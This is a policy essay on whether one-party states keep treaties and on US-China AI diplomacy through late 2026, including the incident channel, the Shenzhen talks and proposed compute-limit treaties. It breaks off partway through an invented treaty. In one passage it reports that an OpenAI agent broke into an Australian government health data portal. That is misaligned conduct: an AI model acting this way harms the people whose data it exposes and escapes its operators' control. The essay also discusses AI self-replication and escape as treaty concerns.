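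In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but by January he was talking of letting the treaty expire and making a better one, as NTI records. He wanted China to take part, but China has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons and says its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries. The US Defense Department estimates that China's warheads number in the low 600s, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects 1,000 by 2030. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Putin jointly criticised Washington over the treaty's expiry, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Russia and the United States were holding no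 talks on the subject.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, one of which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Smaller countries did not help write that pledge, although their citizens may be the ones seeking justice. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported.

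## Do non-democratic governments keep their agreements less often?

Famous examples can support either answer, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons and the United States openly left the ABM and INF treaties. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of alliances, disputes and agreements to see whether a country's form of government predicts its reliability. Early studies mostly compared democracies with non-democracies. Later studies separated different kinds of non-democracy and found that their reliability depends a great deal on whether anyone around the leader can remove him.

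### Why voters might make a promise believable

Scholars usually credit democracies with stable foreign policies, believable signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. IGCC's *Five questions on polarization and international politics*, an interview with the political scientist Rachel Myrick, traces these advantages to leaders' accountability to voters, legislatures, courts and opposition parties.

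McGillivray and Smith (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, proposed one reason why non-democratic governments might keep their agreements less often. They modelled two states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. In their model, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating, but will start afresh with a successor. Citizens can then restore cooperation by replacing the leader, and will do so if that is less burdensome than going without cooperation. This is easy when an election is due anyway, but people will probably put up with the loss if removing the leader takes an uprising and soldiers may shoot. An elected leader therefore has more to fear from cheating, and foreigners who know this have more reason to believe the leader's promises.

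Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argues that cooperation depends on the regimes of both partners. Elected leaders can commit more credibly than autocrats, but they suffer more at home if the other side cheats. Two democracies can therefore rely on each other's promises, and two autocracies can each withstand being cheated. A democracy dealing with an autocracy is the worst combination, because the democracy needs more assurance but gets less. Leeds tested this on relations between pairs of states during the Cold War and found that similar regimes cooperated more than mixed pairs, a category that includes the United States and China.

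### Party colleagues who can punish a leader

In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that any group, not only voters, can hold a leader to his word if it can act together against him, if it thinks worse of a leader who backs down, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Saddam Hussein's inner circle could not do the same because he controlled the security services and filled high offices with relatives and loyalists, who could expect to fall with him.

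Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by examining whether the target of a threat or attack responded with force. If targets believe a threat, they should resist less often. After controlling for power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated that targets resisted democracies and single-party regimes equally often, about 27 per cent of the time. They resisted military regimes 37 per cent of the time and personalist regimes, in which a single leader dominates the party, the army and the state, 48 per cent of the time. They resisted new democracies 44 per cent of the time, perhaps because outsiders could not yet tell whether the new rules would hold.

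Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that tests of this kind overstate democracies' advantage, because democracies rarely have disputes over territory and so can choose more carefully which crises to enter. If they are right, stable democracies have even less of an advantage over single-party regimes than Weeks's figures suggest. A more basic limitation is that Weeks studied threats, not treaties. Carrying out a threat takes days or weeks, whereas a treaty may require restraint for decades, under leaders who had no part in signing it.

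Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) studied something closer to agreements, the cooperative acts between governments recorded in news reports. They expected single-party regimes to cooperate more than personalist or military ones because their leaders are more accountable, find it harder to reverse policy, and are easier for outsiders to understand. The results broadly supported this.

*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014), the study most directly about compliance, compares how often democracies and different types of autocracy sign agreements and keep them. Most types of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies. The exception was what Chyzh calls bossism, in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other governments seem to have adjusted to this, since every type of regime was more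 likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it afterwards. Some of the bosses' failed agreements may therefore have been broken by the other side, so a simple count of failed treaties would exaggerate how far bosses are to blame.

### Personal rule and nuclear weapons

Most research on nuclear proliferation had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek the bomb. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that this comparison hid a large difference among autocracies. In their account, a personal ruler has a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons because a competent army might overthrow him, while a nuclear programme is run by scientists and can deter foreigners from removing him. He also has fewer colleagues who can object to the expense or to sanctions.

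Way and Weeks's evidence covers the years 1946 to 2009. For most of that period they measured personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader controlled the security forces and whether the politburo was a rubber stamp. In a 2012 draft of the article, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years in power, against 2.7 per cent for all other regimes. With a different set of programme dates, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. Part of the gap could reflect incompetence, since Libya's unsuccessful pursuit of a bomb from 1970 to 2003 adds more than thirty years to the total. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In one of these models, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to start a programme in a given year. That estimate rests on very few cases, since the two lists of programmes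 contain only 17 and 15 starts.

Seeking nuclear weapons does not always break an agreement. Mao's China sought them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, so it broke no promise, whereas Libya and Iraq continued their programmes as members of the treaty. The study is therefore better evidence about which governments want nuclear weapons than about which ones break their commitments. The draft also cites work by Miller and Sagan, which found that democracies' commitments to the treaty have been more durable after joining.

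### Is China still a single-party regime in this sense?

These results would favour China if it were governed as it was in the 1990s. Way and Weeks count Mao, but not Jiang Zemin, as a personalist ruler, and they say a professional bureaucracy in modern China can block some of the leader's decisions. But their data end in 2009 and Weeks's earlier data end in 1999, so neither dataset covers the period since Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012.

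Several of the eight questions would now get a different answer. One is whether the leader chooses most of the politburo, and in 2022 Xi filled the party's top committee with his allies. Another is whether the leader has seriously disrupted the normal military hierarchy. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi on the commission that commands the armed forces. In 2018, the year the presidential term limit ended, the China scholar Susan Shirk had already described a return to personalistic rule.

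On the other side, no relative of Xi's is in line to succeed him, and the party still has an organisation in every county. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether senior officials obey Xi because they must or because they agree with him. Still, on the published criteria China has moved a long way towards personal rule, perhaps far enough to count as Chyzh's bossism, the one type of autocracy she found less reliable than a democracy. China may no longer fit the category of single-party regimes, so their good record is a weak reason to trust Beijing.

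### What happens when the leader changes?

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that a change in the groups backing a country's leader made non-democracies more likely to abandon a military alliance early, but had no such effect in democracies. They studied twentieth-century alliances and counted a change only when a new leader came to power with the backing of different groups in society, as when a party of industrial workers replaces a party of landowners. Their finding bears on the concern that frequent elections could make democracies less reliable, because a new president may reject what the last one signed.

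Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the method to other areas. When leaders with different supporters took over, democracies were steadier than non-democracies in their alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly and use of economic sanctions. In trade, both kinds of state became more likely to change policy. Rosendorff and Smith (2015), however, found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization in autocracies but not in democracies. The two results are compatible, since a government can change its trade policy without provoking a legal complaint.

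Democracies change leaders much more often than one-party states, so each change may do less damage to their agreements, though the total may still be considerable. In a one-party state, the risk is concentrated in a few successions. A treaty with China might be very steady for as long as Xi rules but become uncertain when he is replaced, because China has no settled procedure for succession.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object that an unreliable alliance can last for decades if nobody ever calls on it. They looked instead at whether allies joined in when fighting broke out, and found that democracies were less likely to do so. The openness that makes a democracy responsive to its citizens also lets a new majority refuse to honor an old promise.

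Leeds had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2003 article on wars between 1816 and 1944, which found that non-democracies were more likely to violate their alliances. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a violation, because an ally that promised only to stay neutral keeps its word by staying out of the war. Great powers were also more likely to violate their alliances in her data, which is a reason for caution about both the United States and China. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, found no difference between democracies and other regimes once they accounted for how states develop. Overall, the evidence that democracies are more reliable allies is respectable but depends a good deal on the method.

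The advantage may also be shrinking. Myrick argued in a 2025 book that extreme polarisation makes leaders less responsive to the public and less accountable to the opposition, and that this is making the United States a less reliable ally. If a president's own voters will forgive him for breaking any agreement the other party made, the threat of punishment no longer protects those agreements. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that public polarisation reduces foreigners' trust in the United States whichever party holds the White House or Congress.

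### Do treaties change what states do?

Even a reliable compliance rate would be hard to interpret, because states choose which treaties to sign. Suppose that 60 out of 100 countries already keep their emissions of some gas below a proposed limit. Those 60 sign the treaty, and 57 of them stay below the limit. Of the 40 that refuse, only 8 later get below it. Compliance with the limit is then 95 per cent among members and 20 per cent among the rest. That gap would make the treaty look effective even if the 60 had never planned to emit more and the treaty had changed nothing.

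In 2005 Jana von Stein and Beth Simmons disagreed about whether accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement changes how governments behave. Members that accept the article may not restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons had found that governments which accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them. Von Stein replied that these governments differed from others before they accepted it, including in ways that researchers cannot observe directly. When she used a statistical model to estimate the decision to accept and later compliance together, the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded by matching countries that accepted the article with similar ones that did not, and still found that it changed behaviour. Matching can only account for differences that have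 been measured, so it did not resolve von Stein's objection about unobserved ones.

Selection can also explain part of the democratic advantage. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, found that democracies tend to write alliances with more limited duties, such as a duty to consult. This leaves them with fewer promises to break. According to *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, which covers 1971 to 2009, autocracies that expect to rule for a long time are more likely than other autocracies to sign investment treaties. An insecure ruler may need to seize a foreign company's assets to stay in power, so he avoids treaties that prohibit this.

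The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that among highly authoritarian governments, those that practised torture were more likely to sign human rights treaties. They had little to fear from courts at home, so signing had almost no consequences for them. A signature is therefore better evidence of a government's intentions when breaking the treaty would have serious consequences.

### Limits on a technology

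The results on alliances and trade apply only weakly to limits on AI. When a country fails to defend an ally or raises a tariff, the breach is immediately obvious. A government that trains a forbidden system would try to hide it, and nobody can punish a leader for a breach they have not heard about. A democracy has some advantage because an engineer can go to a newspaper or a member of parliament. In a one-party state, the leader's senior colleagues might well know about the project, but Weeks's argument applies only if they disapprove, and they may welcome a secret programme that could give their country a lead.

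Governments mostly control their own armies and tariffs, but private companies build most advanced AI. A state could break an agreed limit on AI by failing to supervise these companies, as China apparently failed to supervise foam makers that used the banned gas CFC-11. Studies that classify governments by who can remove the leader do not measure how well those governments supervise companies.

The research on nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to AI, because it concerns a dangerous technology that governments develop in secret. A personal ruler who wants a bomb to keep foreigners out and his own generals weak could want a powerful AI system for the same reasons, and would have few colleagues able to stop him. But nuclear weapons have little commercial use, while the systems that an AI treaty would restrict might be worth a great deal of money, which would tempt elected governments to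 break the treaty too.

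## What have democracies and one-party states agreed about AI so far?

Since November 2023, China and most of the large democracies have endorsed several texts on AI. These are political commitments rather than treaties, so a government that ignored them would lose some credibility but break no law. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, but it commits its parties to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate that convention, but China did not.

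### The Bletchley Declaration and China's invitation

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the British hosts had prepared. The signatories warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to identify the risks they shared. Each would make its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances and laws. That allowance made it easy for both China and the United States to sign. The declaration puts a strong responsibility for safety on the companies that build advanced AI, but it sets no limits on what they or their governments may do.

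Sunak's decision to invite China divided his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control, and that nobody could expect it to keep agreements made at such a summit. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. He did limit China's role by leaving it out of a meeting on the second day, where a smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies on plans to test new models.

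Truss had objected to China's character and its reliability. Its reliability mattered little, because the declaration committed China to almost nothing. The objection to its character would also have applied to Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy whose invitation caused much less argument, so the dispute was probably as much about rivalry with China as about how it governs itself. China's representative, the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, said at the meeting that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

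Later summits produced different lists of signatories. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. All three endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as did more than 80 other countries and international organisations. India, the host, led the drafting. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. It covers catastrophic risk much less than the Bletchley declaration did.

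### Two resolutions at the United Nations

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It encourages safe and trustworthy AI that helps poorer countries develop. It also calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.

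China led a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It asks richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The last phrase matters to China because American export controls restrict its purchases of advanced chips, but the resolution did not require the United States to lift them.

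Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and both texts exclude military uses, so each government gave up little by co-sponsoring the other's resolution. Still, this was a modest form of co-authorship, because each had to negotiate wording with the other, and the American draft became a text that China was willing to sponsor.

### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Beijing regarded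 the meeting largely as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, the leaders themselves affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to develop military AI prudently. Each government published these points in its own account of the meeting, but there is no treaty. China has not since disowned them. In October 2026, CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by Chinese state television, repeated both.

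This is the only item on the list up to that date that rules out a particular use of AI. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It is also narrow, because a human would still be making the decision if an AI system misread a radar signal and a president had ten minutes to respond to its warning. Neither country can inspect the software in the other's command posts, so each has to take the other's word.

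The Geneva talks did not survive the change of administration in Washington in January 2025, as Asia Society notes.

### Who should run the global talks?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and report every year on AI's capabilities and risks. All UN members can take part in the Dialogue, and the resolution scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and neither covers military AI.

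The consensus did not last. When the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate said the UN was going well beyond its mandate. China and many democracies voted in favour, so the vote did not split democracies from other states.

China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with headquarters probably in that city, and Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries, not to restrict research. At the 2026 conference, on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, Asia Times (2026) reported. An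 organisation that China designs and others join would reverse China's position at Bletchley, and democracies invited to join would have to ask how much of the text they could still change.

Both governments defend these positions by appealing to independence. The United States resists institutions that might constrain it. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China resists groups that exclude it. Asked about the US-China dialogue, its foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply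 chains, the ministry objected to dividing the field along ideological lines or forming exclusive groups (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

### The announcements of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the bilateral talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments described the summit differently, and Liu concluded from their accounts, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), that they did not mean the same thing by "stability".

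Trade negotiators rather than diplomats held the first US-China dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said it took place during the eighth round of economic talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the pre-summit talks to press for a way to report AI incidents. Stan writes that the American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security.

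The leaders then met, and for some hours it seemed that nothing had come of it. On 25 September three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. The analysts were still right in a strict sense, since each government had written its own announcement and there was no joint signed document. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in several places:

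| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its establishment |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The first difference has attracted the most attention. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. Asked about this on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). That does not amount to adopting the term, so the two governments seem to disagree about whether they agreed on the name.

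The discrepancy matters only if people forget what Trump meant. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a later American administration could argue that the channel covers only such systems, while China expected a warning about any dangerous one. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention presumes that the terms of a treaty written in two languages mean the same in each, but that presumption doesn't apply here because these are separate announcements.

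A bigger gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what either side would have to tell the other. Two cases from 2026 show why this is difficult. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News. A hotline between governments would not have helped before then, because no government knew. The same programme described an American report from September that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that troops had begun preparing to board it. The US government might not tell China about a mistake like that, even if the ship had been Chinese.

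By November it was still unclear whether the channel was running. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, had told CCTV News in early October that he understood it already was. But in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as something the two governments were still setting up (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

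### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

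The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm it. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He presents this as his own view, not as something the leaders had settled, and does not mention military decisions. The report uses "AI" in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's, so Chinese officials respected the American wording without adopting it. The report does record that both sides agreed to produce an action plan for "constructive strategic stability".

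Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim, and the leaders may have discussed the point privately. Both governments have a motive to slant their accounts, since Bessent wanted an achievement to announce and Beijing might not want to publicize a limit on its army. After Lima, however, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons, and they have not both confirmed Bessent's claim in that way. What Bessent describes would also be a change of direction for both countries, which had each declined to sign a set of principles on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the principles.

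Bessent's own description leaves it unclear what was agreed. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement rules out a drone picking out and destroying a single truck on its own, but the second may not. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in some sense.

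Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). If so, it would be the two countries' first promise to write AI rules jointly. But he did not say what the rules would cover or give a date for them, and the Chinese account contains no such promise. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the dialogue separately from the leaders' meeting. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The two leaders planned to meet once more in 2026, at an international summit in the United States.

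### Rules, values and limits on development

The Lima statement comes closest to a coexistence rule, because a country that let a machine launch its missiles would endanger every other country, and a government can keep a human in charge without holding elections. The incident channel is a second example, although it is a procedure, like the 1963 hotline, and does not restrict what anyone may do. Bessent's point about military decisions would be a third if China confirmed it and the two governments said which decisions they meant.

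The declarations from Bletchley and New Delhi and the two resolutions of 2024 are mainly statements of values and aims. The American-led resolution goes furthest into domestic affairs, because it calls on governments to give up AI systems that violate the rights of their own people. China co-sponsored it five years after Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang were using a computer system to pick out people for investigation. A government risks little by endorsing a value when nobody will check how it behaves. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue instead exist to gather evidence and let governments talk, and could in time help to prepare rules.

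None of these texts limits AI development. They don't cap computing power, ban any kind of research, or require developers to stop training a model that turns out to be dangerous. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the new dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Neither government seemed to want one. When the heads of several American AI companies called for tighter regulation in September 2026, Trump described fears about the technology as a conspiracy to help China, and Chinese state-backed media described the warnings as scaremongering to help the United States.

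## Can a one-party state legitimately co-author limits on AI development?

A treaty limiting AI development would go well beyond anything the United States and China have agreed to so far. Some supporters of such limits want China to help write them, while others want democracies to settle the terms among themselves and then offer them to everyone else.

### Should democracies set the terms?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of leadership in AI by democracies. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it.

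In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a surveillance state that it has already used against Uyghurs. He opposed selling it any chips or chip-making tools. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but made an exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. He also raised the stronger view that people cannot accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful enough, though he did not quite adopt it.

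In June, Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Countries "less naturally aligned" with the democracies could join later if they met its standards. Like Rawls, Amodei would therefore admit some governments that are not liberal democracies, depending partly on how they treat their own people. But countries that joined later would be accepting the founders' standards without having helped write them.

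By September, Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard quotes the essay's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and explains that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only by as much as they were ahead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again supported both coordination with China and export controls, and welcomed the new incident channel. He rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

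*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". It also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who found it contradictory to admit that a global slowdown needs China while trying to hold China back.

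The two aims are compatible in principle. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties with it. But a government that expects a treaty to preserve its rival's lead has little reason to sign. Bauschard adds that if Chinese leaders believed an overwhelming American advantage was near, they might first act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects the whole strategy as contrary to American security.

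### Treaties with China as an author

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, published a draft treaty in which China would be a founder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until it can be done safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues expect such a system to be uncontrollable and think it might cause human extinction.

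The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could add other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number small so that the council can change the rules quickly.

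This would make China an equal in the negotiations and give it shared control of the rules afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' lead in AI, and do not claim that China's government represents its people well. They admit that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course carries more of that risk.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed a worldwide limit on computing for AI, with negotiations to create an international agency to enforce it. A universal treaty would give smaller countries a better claim to have helped write the rules, though it might take longer to negotiate.

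At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, signed a statement calling for red lines in AI development. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This shows that people from both political systems can defend such a limit without first agreeing about elections. The Chinese signatories spoke as scientists, however, and could not commit their government.

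### Could a limit work without China?

Democracies could probably manage a short delay alone. In November Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

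How long the lead would last is uncertain. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. The gap in computing power looks much wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A training run that took one month on Colossus 2 would take about fourteen months at the Chinese site.

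China is closer to the United States in AI models than in data centres. China's best models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, trail the leading American systems by months rather than years. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads this group. Nobody can recall weights once people around the world have copied them, so a limit that only democracies observed would leave a strong alternative in circulation.

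A low ceiling also makes China's shortage of chips less important. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a thousand of them working at half speed would reach the institute's proposed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 23 days. China has far more computing power than that. Export controls may stop it from matching the largest American training runs, but they cannot keep it under a ceiling this low.

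A limit meant to last for years therefore needs China's cooperation. That is a good reason to negotiate with its government, but it does not show that the government has a right to help set the limit, just as a kidnapper gains no moral authority when the police need his cooperation to free a hostage.

### Who has the right to write rules for AI?

The Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have criticised the habit of judging AI governance only by its results. In 2022 they argued that legitimacy also depends on procedure and requires at least a democratic minimum, and concluded that much of existing global AI governance falls short. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, notes one implication, which is that the decision process may have to be open to democratic influence, and that it may matter a great deal which bodies adopt the rules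 and where their authority comes from.

By this standard, a treaty co-written by a government that its people cannot remove has a serious defect, even if the terms are sensible. The defect matters less for a promise not to endanger foreigners, because a government needs little authorisation from its people to make one. It matters more for terms that set the exact limit on AI development, define inspectors' powers, or require sacrifices beyond what safety requires.

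In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel used Rawls to approach the related question of which principles AI systems should follow, and who has the right to choose them, when people disagree deeply about morality. He thought theorists should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than for the one true morality. They could do this, for example, by drawing on a shared commitment to human rights or by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

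Gabriel was writing about the values inside AI systems, and a limit on development can often leave open what those values should be. The United States and China can agree on how large a training run may be without agreeing on what the resulting model should output about Taiwan. A rule about model outputs is much harder to agree on, because the two governments would have to settle the kind of disagreement Gabriel describes.

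### An invented treaty with five clauses

Imagine that American and Chinese officials draft the following treaty, which is invented and which other countries may join:

1. No party may train an AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing, or let anyone in its territory do so.
2. Inspectors from the other parties may visit large data centres and check how the chips are being used.
3. Each party must promptly warn the others when an AI system escapes its operators' control and could cause harm abroad.
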